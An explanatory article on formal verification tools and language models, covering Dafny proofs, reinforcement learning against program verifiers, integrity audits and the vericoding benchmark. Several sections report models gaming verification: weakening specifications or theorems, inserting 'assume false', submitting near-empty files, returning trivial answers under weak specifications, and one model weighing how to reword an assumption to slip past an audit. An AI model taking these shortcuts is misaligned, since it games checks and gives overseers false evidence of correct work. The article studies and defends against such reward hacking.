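# Formal verification tools in the development of language models

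## What formal verification is and where it can enter a language model's development

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, with a computer checking the proof. The system is usually a program, but it can also be a circuit, a communication protocol or a set of access rules. Researchers have verified a C compiler, cryptographic libraries and the seL4 operating system kernel, but for decades the method took too much labour to use on most software. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, increase the need for verification because they write large amounts of code that people may not read closely. They can also now write many of the proofs, which reduces the labour.

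Most software is tested rather than formally verified. A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a function might search a list for a target number and return its position, or the length of the list if the target isn't there. If the programmer's loop stops one position too early and the function returns the position where it stopped, every test that looks for a number in the list will still pass. This includes tests where the target is the last item, because the loop happens to stop at that position. Only a search of a non-empty list for a missing number exposes the bug. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a passing test suite shows that no tested input triggered a bug, but doesn't show what happens on other inputs.

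A proof can cover lists of every length and every target at once, but unlike a test suite, it needs a general account of what the function should do. This account is called a specification, and it is written in a logical language precise enough for a machine to check the function against it. A single function's specification typically has a precondition, which states what must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result. The proof guarantees the postcondition only for inputs that satisfy the precondition.

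### Three families of tools

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the user supplies a mathematical statement and a proof of it. The statement may be about numbers, or it may claim that a program always behaves in a certain way. These tools go back to Automath in 1967, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher. Users rarely write out every logical step. They call tactics, which are programs that fill in steps, and then the kernel, the small part of the assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, checks the result. Tactics can therefore be complicated. Even a bug in one doesn't threaten the soundness of the system, as Lean's reference manual explains, because the kernel still checks whatever the tactic produced. A failed attempt leaves the user with an unproved goal or a rejected step, though the statement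 may still be true.

Program verifiers, such as Dafny, Verus and Nagini, automate much of the proof-writing. The user supplies code, a specification and some hints. The verifier turns these into proof obligations, the logical claims that must all hold for the program to count as verified, and passes them to an SMT solver. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be true together. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use a solver to check whether a claim follows from some assumptions. One gives the solver the assumptions together with the *negation* of the claim. If the solver returns "unsat", no situation makes the assumptions true and the claim false, so the claim follows.

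When a program verifier cannot prove an obligation, it reports which one failed and where it arose in the source code. *AxDafny* (2026) uses this information to guide a language model. The cause of the failure can still be hard to find. According to a post on the Dafny project's blog, the specification may be wrong, the code may be wrong, or both may be right and the solver needs another hint.

A model checker does not need a proof from the user. The user describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them, and writes a rule such as "two processes never use the printer at the same time". The tool then searches the reachable states for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run from the start to the violation. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, reports that some people use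 model checkers only for the counterexamples. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes how Amazon Web Services made a specification language of this tradition, Leslie Lamport's TLA+, central to its work on critical services.

Model checking is difficult for large systems because the number of possible states grows so quickly. Ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion combined states, and each additional ten-state process multiplies that number by ten. Better ways of representing sets of states have made it possible to check much larger systems, and Clarke and colleagues put the largest examples at more than 10^120 states. However, the search covers only the user's description of the system, so it won't find anything the real system does that the description leaves out.

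Each of these tools has a trusted base, which is everything unproved that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. For a Lean proof, it includes the kernel, the underlying logic and the definitions used in the theorem's statement. Dafny's is larger and includes the translation from code to formulas, the SMT solver, and the compiler that turns verified source code into executable code. Proof checkers, including Lean's, also have bugs, which matter more when a proof's author may be trying to get around the checker. Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For such cases they recommend a stricter tool, comparator, which can check the same proof with several independently written kernels.

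### A linear search, proved

The search function from the beginning is a good first function to verify. The Dafny version below adapts a teaching example from Smith and Tinelli's *Reasoning about Programs with Arrays in Dafny*. An array is a list with positions numbered from 0. The keyword `ensures` introduces a postcondition, `==>` means "implies", and the text after `//` is a label for the human reader.

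```dafny
method Search(xs: array<int>, target: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= xs.Length                          // range
  ensures pos < xs.Length ==> xs[pos] == target          // match
  ensures pos == xs.Length ==>
    forall j :: 0 <= j < xs.Length ==> xs[j] != target   // absence
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < xs.Length
    invariant 0 <= pos <= xs.Length                      // bounds
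    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> xs[j] != target  // searched
  {
    if xs[pos] == target { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The range postcondition requires the answer to be between 0 and the length of the array. The match postcondition requires that if the method returns a position less than the length, that position holds the target. The absence postcondition requires that if the method returns the length, meaning "not found", no position in the array holds the target.

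The loop is the hard part, because a verifier cannot determine in advance how many times it will run. The user therefore supplies loop invariants, statements that are true when the loop begins and after every pass. Dafny has to prove both, as in a proof by mathematical induction, and may then rely on the invariants once the loop ends.

At the start, `pos` is 0. The bounds invariant is then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ length, which is true because an array's length is never negative. The searched invariant is about the positions below 0. It is also true because there are no such positions, and any claim about all members of an empty set is true.

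Now assume that both invariants hold at the start of some pass. The loop condition also holds, or the pass would not have begun, so `pos` is less than the length and reading `xs[pos]` is safe. Two things can happen:

- The number at `pos` equals the target, and the method returns. The range postcondition follows from the loop condition, and the match postcondition is exactly what the `if` has just tested. The absence postcondition applies only when `pos` equals the length, which it doesn't.
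- The number at `pos` differs from the target, and `pos` goes up by one. For whole numbers, `pos < length` gives `pos + 1 <= length`, so the bounds invariant still holds. The positions below the new `pos` are the ones below the old `pos`, which the searched invariant already covered, plus the old `pos` itself, which the code has just examined. So the searched invariant holds again.

In the bounds step, for example, the solver receives the assumptions 0 ≤ pos ≤ length and pos < length, along with the negated claim, that pos + 1 is below 0 or above the length. No whole numbers satisfy all of these conditions, so the solver returns "unsat" and the obligation is proved.

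If the loop runs to its end, its condition has become false, so `pos` is at least the length. By the bounds invariant, `pos` is also at most the length, so the two are equal. Substituting the length for `pos` in the searched invariant gives exactly the absence postcondition. The match postcondition no longer applies, and the range postcondition follows immediately. Dafny also proves that the loop terminates, because the distance between `pos` and the length shrinks by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.

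This last argument fails for the early-stopping bug from the beginning, where the loop condition is `pos < xs.Length - 1`. The loop can end with `pos` at the final position without establishing that the target is there. Dafny reports that it cannot prove the match postcondition, even if nobody thought to test a search for a missing number.

Dafny also rejects the program if the searched invariant is deleted, although the code is still correct. Dafny's introductory guide explains, for a nearly identical case, that without the invariant the proof has no record that the loop has covered all the elements. The invariant is a proof annotation, which the verifier needs but which has no effect when the program runs.

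### A useless program that verifies

Suppose the author of the specification leaves out the absence postcondition. The other two look sensible: the answer is in range, and if the method reports a position, the target is there. This one-line body now verifies:

```dafny
  pos := xs.Length;
```

The program reports "not found" for every array and every target. Dafny is right to accept it, because the range postcondition holds and the match postcondition never applies. Smith and Tinelli use the same trick to show their students why the contract needs strengthening. The program meets its specification without doing what anyone wanted, and this difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted is the specification gap.

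One form of the gap can be measured. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) counts a specification as strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and as weak if it allows more than one for some valid input. To show weakness, the paper's tool searches for a second program that verifies against the same specification, and an input on which the two programs return different outputs. For example, one benchmark method is supposed to compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, while the program `result := 0` returns 0 and also verifies.

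Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 of them, or 85%, had weak specifications. Many were already labeled weak, but in one benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labeled "strong" were also weak. As an example outside benchmarks, they cite IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. Other researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still verified.

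A specification that is weak in this sense can still be acceptable. The full search specification above is weak because, when searching for 7 in the array 7, 4, 7, it lets the method return either position of the number, which many callers would accept. Requiring that no earlier position hold the target would allow only the first position, and the same loop satisfies that stricter version. A strong specification can also be useless, such as one that demanded `pos == 0` for every input. Counting allowed outputs can show that a requirement is too loose, but not whether a tight requirement is the right one.

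A high verification rate can mean little when a language model writes the specification along with the code. Vempaty and colleagues re-ran an existing method for generating Dafny code, using Claude Opus 4.7, on a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved mostly that they terminate and don't crash. The model was following its instructions, since the example in the prompt had no postcondition either. The result is therefore better evidence of a flaw in "percentage verified" as a measure than of a flaw in the model. The team's own system forces every program to refer to a separately written specification, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on two benchmarks. A faulty specification is the most likely cause, though a failed test alone doesn't establish that. Tests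 remain useful after a proof because they come from someone's separate idea of what the program should do.

### Why the tools need help

No tool can correctly decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. Rice's theorem, from 1951, rules out a general method for deciding any property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or none has. Suppose, for example, that a tool could always tell whether a program is a correct search. For any program Q, one could build a new program that runs Q, ignores its result, and then performs a correct search. The new program is a correct search exactly when Q stops. Someone could therefore use the tool to determine, for every Q, whether Q stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

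The theorem concerns only a single method that works for *all* programs, so people can still prove particular programs correct. They do this in several ways, including by writing annotations, as in the search example. *Loop Invariants*, a tutorial for the Go program verifier Gobra, warns that no general procedure finds the invariants a proof needs, though practice helps.

Users can also settle for bounded model checking, which looks for violations within a fixed number of steps. Clarke and colleagues describe a circuit with 9,510 storage elements in which it found a 37-step bug in 69 seconds. If it finds nothing, a longer path to a violation may still exist. Another option is to use only certain kinds of formula, such as those that only add and compare whole numbers, for which solvers have methods that always reach an answer. For other formulas, solvers rely on heuristics, which can fail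 on facts that look obvious. For example, in *Dissect-and-Restore*, Wang, Guanciale and colleagues (2025) had to state explicitly for Dafny that two ways of cutting up a sequence give the same piece.

### Where the tools can enter

Formal verification can enter a language model's development as early as training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A verifier can supply the score. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists systems that do this for mathematics, where a theorem prover checks each proof, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) applies the approach to programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows that such a reward can reject a correct program because it lacks an invariant,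 or accept a useless one because its specification is weak. The second error can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the intended task. Under the weakened search specification, `pos := xs.Length` would receive the full reward, and it is easier to write than the real search because it needs no invariants.

After training, a verifier can check the code a model writes. In vericoding, a term from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a person supplies the specification, and the model writes both the code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) thinks this suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. He expects the difficulty to move to the specification. That seems right, and the specification also needs protection from the model, since *Machine-Generated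 Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Lean's comparator addresses this by checking the theorem the model proved against a trusted copy the user wrote beforehand.

Verification can also run in deployment, on individual answers and actions. Suppose a shop doesn't take back sale items, but its chatbot tells a customer that a sale item is returnable. Software can translate that answer into logic and use a solver to check whether it contradicts the shop's rules. Automatic translation from ordinary language into a formal language is called autoformalization. Here it becomes part of the trusted base, because if the translation is wrong, the solver checks a claim the chatbot didn't make. Actions are easier to formalize. When an agent (a model that acts through software tools) tries to delete a file or send a payment,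 the request already has a fixed format, so a program can compare it with a written policy before the action runs.

Finally, the proof can be about the model itself. It might put an upper limit on the probability that a model, given a certain prompt, produces text that breaks a certain rule. This is much harder than verifying the search function, which has one loop, and a person can say what each pass accomplishes. A language model consists of billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody has annotated them with invariants. The specification is also a problem, because "never gives harmful advice" has no agreed translation into logic.

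Verifying a model's output is therefore separate from verifying the model. When Dafny accepts the search function, the result holds regardless of who or what wrote it, so the model doesn't need to be part of the trusted base. But the result gives no assurance about the next program the model writes, or about anything the model does where no checker is running. Using a verifier as a training reward may make correct programs more frequent, but each new program still needs its own proof.

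## Training a model against a program verifier: the Berkeley and AWS experiment

The best-known models trained with a proof checker write mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and the open-source DeepSeek-Prover both learned by writing proofs in Lean, with rewards based on whether Lean accepted them. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In his May 2026 MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan stresses that nobody had to label the models' attempts by hand.

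Programs are harder to train on than mathematics, partly because there are few verified programs to learn from. When Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) collected public Dafny code for *Re:Form*, only about 1,200 usable programs remained after cleaning. Another reason is that nearly all of a weak model's attempts fail, and a pass-or-fail reward gives a proof that is one step short the same score as a file that doesn't compile.

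Tan, Yan's team and the Berkeley and AWS researchers all use Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. For K independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, Tan gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures, and is therefore useful, as 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. With eight attempts, that chance is 99% when the model succeeds half the time, but under 8% when it succeeds one time in a hundred.

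A model can also get its reward by changing what the verifier has to prove. It can weaken a postcondition, add a precondition that rules out the difficult inputs, or write `assume false`. In Dafny, `assume` makes the verifier take a statement as true without proof. Since anything follows from a contradiction, every later proof obligation then succeeds.

In October 2026, George Ma and colleagues at UC Berkeley and AWS published *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. The paper addresses both problems with a reward that gives partial credit for unfinished proofs and penalizes attempts to change the task.

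### Two tasks and a live verifier

Ma's team trained five open Qwen models, with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program and its specification, with all the proof annotations removed, and has to write new ones. For the linear search, that would mean finding the loop invariants. In code generation, the model receives only the specification and has to write both the program and the annotations.

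The tasks come from DafnyBench and SWE-Proof. DafnyBench consists of human-written Dafny programs, mostly textbook algorithms and small libraries, and its median specification has 16 lines. SWE-Proof pairs each of 500 real issues from widely used Python projects with a small stand-in program that captures the behaviour a fix must produce. Nagini, a verifier for Python, checks the stand-in, not the project's own code, against a specification. The median specification in SWE-Proof has 117 lines.

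The model works on a task for up to 20 turns. On each turn it can run the verifier, run the program on an input, check its work for forbidden changes, or submit an answer. After a failed verification it receives the verifier's report and can revise. It may submit several times, and only the best submission counts. The surrounding software computes the score from the verifier's output and ignores the model's own assessment of its success.

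### Partial credit for an unfinished proof

The reward starts from the obligation ratio, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the required proof succeeded. Every obligation belongs to one of five categories, and the weights depend on the task:

| Category | What the verifier must prove | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | The result is as specified | 1.0 | 0.5 |
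| Preconditions | Each call respects the called function's requirements | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Safety | For example, no read outside an array | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loop invariants | They hold at the start and after every pass | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Termination | The program stops | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For a category c, let N_c be the number of obligations the task requires, e_c the number of failures the verifier reports, and w_c the weight. The obligation ratio Ω is a weighted average over the categories that the task contains:

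```
r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

Ω = (sum of w_c × r_c) / (sum of w_c)
```

Suppose a code generation task has three postconditions and two safety obligations, and an attempt fails one postcondition. The postconditions then contribute 2/3 with weight 1.0, and safety contributes 1 with weight 0.5:

```
Ω = (1.0 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / (1.0 + 0.5) ≈ 0.78
```

With equal weights, the attempt would get 0.83. The unequal weights make it harder to earn most of the credit by proving the easy obligations and leaving the main one unproved. The team also fixes each N_c before the episode begins, so a model can't raise its ratio by adding the trivial invariant `true`.

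Annotation repair also gives partial credit through hidden probes, which are annotations from a reference proof that the model is not shown. The software inserts each probe into the model's program as a separate claim and checks whether the verifier can prove it from the model's own annotations. It can't insert probes as loop invariants, because a verifier may assume an invariant at the start of an iteration while proving that it still holds at the end, so the probe would be assumed in its own proof. The team compared the two methods on programs with deliberately empty annotations. Most probes passed when inserted as invariants, and only about a third as many passed when inserted as separate claims. Probes that the verifier can prove without any annotations are dropped, which removes about two thirds of the probes on DafnyBench and leaves most of its repair tasks with none.

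The ratio is only a rough guide to progress, and in the paper's logs it ranked a wrong program above a correct one. The program had to find the first pair of numbers with a given sum in an unsorted array, but the model began with an algorithm that works only on sorted arrays. Dafny rejected several of the program's loop invariants but still assumed them when it checked the postconditions, so the program got a ratio of 1.0. Two submissions later, the model wrote a correct program without invariants, and the ratio fell to 0.67. Partial credit can therefore reward a false invariant, although a complete proof still scores far more than either program did.

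### The audit and the full score

Every submission also goes through a two-part integrity audit. The specification check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. Formatting changes pass, but a weaker, stronger, missing or additional clause fails. The proof check searches for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as `assume`, an unproved lemma, or an instruction to skip part of the program.

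The score s combines the obligation ratio with the audit's result. Each square bracket below equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and a submission that fails the audit doesn't count as verified:

```
s = Ω − 1.0 × [audit failed]
      − 3.0 × [proof check failed]
      + 2.0 × [verified, with the proof intact]
```

The attempt from the example can be compared with other ways to end an episode:

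| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the given specification | 3 |
| The unfinished proof in the example | 0.78 |
| Complete proof of an altered specification | at most 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| "Proof" that assumes what it should prove | at most −2 |

In one logged episode, the model submitted an almost empty file, which Dafny accepted because nothing remained to prove. The file also lacked the specification, so these penalties reduced its score to −0.6. On its next turn, the model restored the program, added the missing invariant and received the full score of 3.

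Another task was impossible. Its specification required a whole number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y is more than 2 above x, but no such number exists when x is 4 and y is 8. The model worked this out and wrote `assume false`. Dafny accepted the program, but the audit lowered the score to −3. The model then considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit, but reached its length limit before submitting again. It had no action for reporting that the specification was impossible, so the most it could honestly earn was partial credit.

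Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model. After training, the largest model's failure rate fell to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the model stopped using the shortcuts the audit detects. It is weaker evidence about other shortcuts, because the proof check relies on a list for each language and, as the researchers acknowledge, is only as good as that list.

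### A second model for the proof

Small and mid-sized models are usually better at writing programs than at proving them, so Ma's team first trained a copy of the model on annotation repair, froze it, and used it as a proof specialist during code generation. The software scores each submission as written, then again after the specialist has replaced its annotations, and keeps the higher score. Bad annotations from the specialist therefore can't lower a submission's score, and the specialist's version has to pass the same audit as the original.

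For the largest model, the specialist raised the best result on DafnyBench code generation from 88.7% to 93.5%. In 165 of 1,589 test episodes, the model's own version failed verification and the specialist's passed. At 1.7 billion parameters, the specialist made no real difference, probably because it was too weak at proofs.

### What training achieved

The results below are for the 35-billion-parameter model on tasks kept out of training. A program counts as a success if it passes both the verifier and the audit. The model never trained on Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, or on any Rust tasks.

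| Test | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 124 | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 129 | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 109 | 56.3% | 100% |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 58 | 3.1% | 68.8% |
| Verus, code generation | 93 | 17.2% | 36.6% |
| Verus, annotation repair | 84 | 9.5% | 13.1% |

These are large gains, but the exact figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers tested each run every five steps and reported the best checkpoint, choosing it on the same tasks they used for the final figure. The SWE-Proof percentages may also be based on a different number of tasks than stated. No whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3%, and none out of 58 gives 3.1% or 68.8%, but all four SWE-Proof percentages fit a set of 32 tasks or a multiple of 32.

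The Verus result is the best evidence that the model learned something general about proofs, but it is uneven. After training, 70% of the model's turns on Verus code generation contained no action the software could read, and the gain on Verus annotation repair was too small to distinguish from chance.

To test whether partial credit helped, the team repeated the DafnyBench training with a reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 for anything else. The model scored 71.0% on code generation, compared with 93.5% with partial credit. On annotation repair, the two rewards produced similar scores of 75.2% and 76.7%, a difference of two tasks. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions produced scores of 53.2% on code generation and 60.9% on repair, both lower than before training. The researchers suggest that finished proofs don't show a model what to do when its current proof is failing.

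The team attributes the weakness of the pass-or-fail reward to groups in which every attempt fails. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model succeeded about equally often on both DafnyBench tasks, yet partial credit made a large difference on only one of them. The case for partial credit is clearer on SWE-Proof annotation repair, where almost nothing verified at first and the model still improved to 68.8%. But the team didn't report a pass-or-fail run for that task.

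A further experiment tested whether these skills help with ordinary software. For each SWE-Proof issue, the model had to submit a verified stand-in program and a patch to the real project. The project's own tests, which the model never saw, graded the patch. Over training, the share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5% with the specialist. Without it, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear upward trend. Since the reward in both runs also included the test results, and no run trained on patches alone, the experiment doesn't show how much the proofs contributed.

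The experiment shows that a proved stand-in does not guarantee a working fix. In the final round of testing with the specialist, 87.2% of the stand-ins verified, but only 72.5% of the patches passed. So for at least 16 of the 109 issues, the model proved the required behaviour in the stand-in but failed to produce it in the project.

### When the specification is the weak point

The audit can catch any edit to the specification it was given, but it can't detect a specification gap. Tan's thesis shows what a model can learn when that gap is large.

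Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming-contest problems translated into Dafny. A verified program earned 1 point, and a program that compiled but didn't verify earned 0.1. A check rejected programs that changed the specification or used some of the known ways to bypass the verifier. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read the logged answers to five of those problems and found that the model had been exploiting the specifications, a form of reward hacking that Tan calls specification hacking in the thesis.

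The specification for one problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the answer not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. In another problem, about the area of a farm, the specification used a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program just called that function. Both programs pass an audit because neither changes the specification or adds an assumption.

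These two programs harm training in different ways. The cowbell program is wrong, and training on it teaches the model to write wrong programs wherever the specification allows them. The farm program gives the right answer and might be acceptable to a user, but training on it teaches the model nothing about solving the problem. The five problems show that both things happen, but they are too few to show how often.

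Tan next had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate the tasks for difficulty, faithfulness to the original problem and leaked answers. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed the filter. The reward was much harder to earn on these, peaking at 0.247 on held-out tasks and ending at 0.097. Better specifications had made the reward a more accurate measure of correctness, but the model being trained earned it so rarely that training stalled.

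A larger model with up to four attempts per task did better, ending with 31.1% of held-out tasks verified, but it rarely repaired a failed proof. In the logged test episodes, it failed its first attempt 233 times and recovered in only three of those cases. The Berkeley and AWS model recovered much more often. Late in its training on DafnyBench code generation, 54% of the episodes that began with a failed submission ended in a proof, up from 38% early on. It had more turns and a specialist to help it, so the difference can't be credited to the reward alone.

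The problem gets worse if the model writes the specification, because an audit then has no original to compare it with. Yan and colleagues trained models to write specifications describing given programs. They first rewarded specifications that compiled and verified. The verification rate went up, but the specifications got worse. Some postconditions had nothing to do with the program, such as `ensures "abc" == "abc"` and `ensures 500 <= 5000`.

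Their remedy was an extra reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny can check this with two implications:

```
reference precondition ⇒ generated precondition

reference precondition ⇒
    (generated postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)
```

The first implication requires the new specification to allow every input that the reference allows. The second requires it to guarantee at least as much about the result as the reference does. For the linear search, a specification that guaranteed only that the returned index is in range would fail the second check, because being in range doesn't imply that the target is at that index.

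The extra reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the verification rate. When the researchers examined 115 failures of a model trained with it, only four involved trivial specifications, a crude form of cheating. Another 60 had specifications that were weaker than the reference or didn't match it, and the remaining 51 could not be verified.

The method also needs a reference specification for every training program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, and Dafny confirmed only that they were true of the code. If a reference omits something important, the trained model can omit it too without penalty. The method is therefore useful for teaching a model to write specifications on problems where good ones already exist. It can't certify a specification that has no reference, and users usually wouldn't have one.

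### What it costs to run a verifier during training

Training calls the verifier many times. Tan estimates that the first run alone, on eight graphics processors, made 199,662 calls to Dafny. In the Berkeley and AWS experiment, one training step for the largest model could involve 32 tasks, eight episodes per task and 20 turns per episode, or 5,120 possible calls, not counting the specialist's. If these calls ran one after another and each reached its 30-second time limit, the step would take more than 42 hours.

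Each training step took about an hour. Ma's team ran the checks in parallel, in isolated sandboxes, while the model was still writing other answers. They stored the results so that they didn't have to check an unchanged program twice. Nagini is slow to start, so they kept copies of it running between calls, which cut the time per call roughly tenfold. Updating the model took just over half of each step, and generating text took about a third. Everything else, including verification, took the remaining time.

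Each check also had a time limit, 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 for Nagini, and the software treated a timeout as a failure. A correct program whose proof needs 40 seconds in Dafny therefore earns no bonus, and training favours programs that the solver can handle quickly.

The language model accounts for most of the computation. Each main run used 32 A100 processors for about a week. The whole project took around 30,000 processor-hours, about half of them for the reported runs. Yan and colleagues needed less because they used smaller models and shorter episodes. Their 14-billion-parameter model took 64 processors about 36 hours, or roughly 2,300 processor-hours.

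### Behaviour that has no specification

A verifier can reward only what someone has specified in its language. This reward does not depend on whether the code is readable or fast enough, or whether anyone should have asked for it. Training can still change the model's behaviour in these respects, because the reward does not penalize such changes.

In the Berkeley and AWS logs, the model's average response shrank from about 3,950 tokens (word fragments) to about 1,300 during training on DafnyBench code generation. The model had stopped restating the specification and describing its plans, neither of which earned any reward. The shorter responses are an improvement for a benchmark, but a programmer who has to decide whether the specification was right might have wanted the explanation.

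The trained model almost never cheated by altering a specification when an audit checked for it and the penalty was large. The researchers didn't test whether, without an audit, it would also leave a failing unit test unchanged or admit that it couldn't finish a task.

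## Writing code from formal specifications: the vericoding benchmark

A model can also write verified code without special training if it receives a specification and a few chances to correct its mistakes. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding*, by a team from the Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT, measured how often this worked on 12,504 formal specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Nine off-the-shelf models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, tried to write programs and proofs for them. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks.

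These rates are already out of date. By May 2026, a single model could solve 95% of a selection of the Lean tasks. Getting a good specification is now the harder problem.

### What the models had to do

One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers of any length. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the smallest place first, so the list 1, 1 stands for 3. The specification includes a function, `str2int`, that converts such a list into an ordinary number. In simplified notation, it reads:

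```
requires: v1 and v2 contain only 0s and 1s
ensures:  result contains only 0s and 1s
          str2int(result) = str2int(v1) + str2int(v2)
```

The team wrote the binary arithmetic tasks itself. Other tasks came from existing verification benchmarks, with the programs and proofs removed. The rest began as ordinary programming exercises or as documentation for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and had to be turned into formal specifications. Language models then translated many specifications from one verification language into another. The team's experiments used only the 10,868 tasks that remained after compilation and quality checks.

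Each task was a file with marked gaps for the code and the proof. The model filled the gaps, and the verifier checked the completed file. If the check failed, the model received its failed attempt and the error messages, and tried again. It had five attempts per task, or ten for binary arithmetic.

The model could fill in only the gaps, so it couldn't edit the specification. The software also rejected known ways of skipping a proof, such as `assume false` in Dafny or `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The team anticipated that a model might comment out the specification between two gaps by opening a comment in the first and closing it in the second, but no model tried this.

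The specifications were not always reliable. The team inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% of these had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of the successes in the sample, the model solved a different task from the one intended.

### Why the languages differ

The headline rates count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model did considerably worse, and the results also varied between groups of tasks:

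| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, any model | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| All tasks, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| VerifiedCogen (172 tasks), any model | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| Binary arithmetic (62 tasks), any model | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Dafny's solver finds most of the proof steps, but in Lean the model has to write much more of the proof itself. The models received the state of their Lean proof only when an attempt failed, whereas a person working in Lean sees the remaining goals after every step. The team also suspects that the models' training data contained far more Lean mathematics than Lean programs.

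Dafny and Verus both use an SMT solver, so automation can't explain the gap between them. But Dafny integers can be any size, while most Rust integers have a maximum, and a Verus proof has to show that no calculation exceeds it. Verus is also newer, so models have had fewer examples to learn from.

The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. The Lean rate excludes 4,006 tasks from FVAPPS, a source with weaker specifications and no Dafny or Verus versions. The models solved 42% of these, and including them would raise the Lean rate to about 36%. The models solved only 7.6% of the 603 NumPy tasks that are included, which were written with a new Lean feature. Without these tasks, the rate would rise to about 33%.

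VerifiedCogen, a collection of Rust programs from JetBrains Research, allows a fairer comparison because the same 172 tasks exist in all three languages. The languages rank in the same order on these tasks, with large gaps between them. On binary arithmetic, however, Lean scores higher than Verus, so the languages alone don't determine the order.

### The same tasks in 2026

Leo Yao (2026) repeated part of the experiment in an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, using 423 Lean tasks selected from the three sources with the most reliable specifications. Using essentially the original procedure with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of the same tasks the year before, so the newer model made little difference by itself.

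Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, keep the whole conversation instead of only its last failed attempt, and search Lean's mathematical library. The model solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls, each of which could be a search or a submission, and 95.0% within fifty. Yao made the three changes together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most. The ten-call run cost about $65, or 15 cents per task, on the optimistic assumption that rereading the earlier conversation was free.

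The selection includes all 189 tasks from an earlier benchmark, *VERINA*. In *VERINA*'s original tests, the best model, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on only 4.9% of the proofs. GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of these tasks in Yao's fifty-call run.

A program can also avoid the intended work by calling a function from the specification, as the farm program in Tan's thesis did. In one logged attempt at binary addition, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed converting both inputs to ordinary numbers with the specification's function, adding them, and converting the sum back. The Dafny and Verus versions partly prevent this by making such specification functions available only in proofs.

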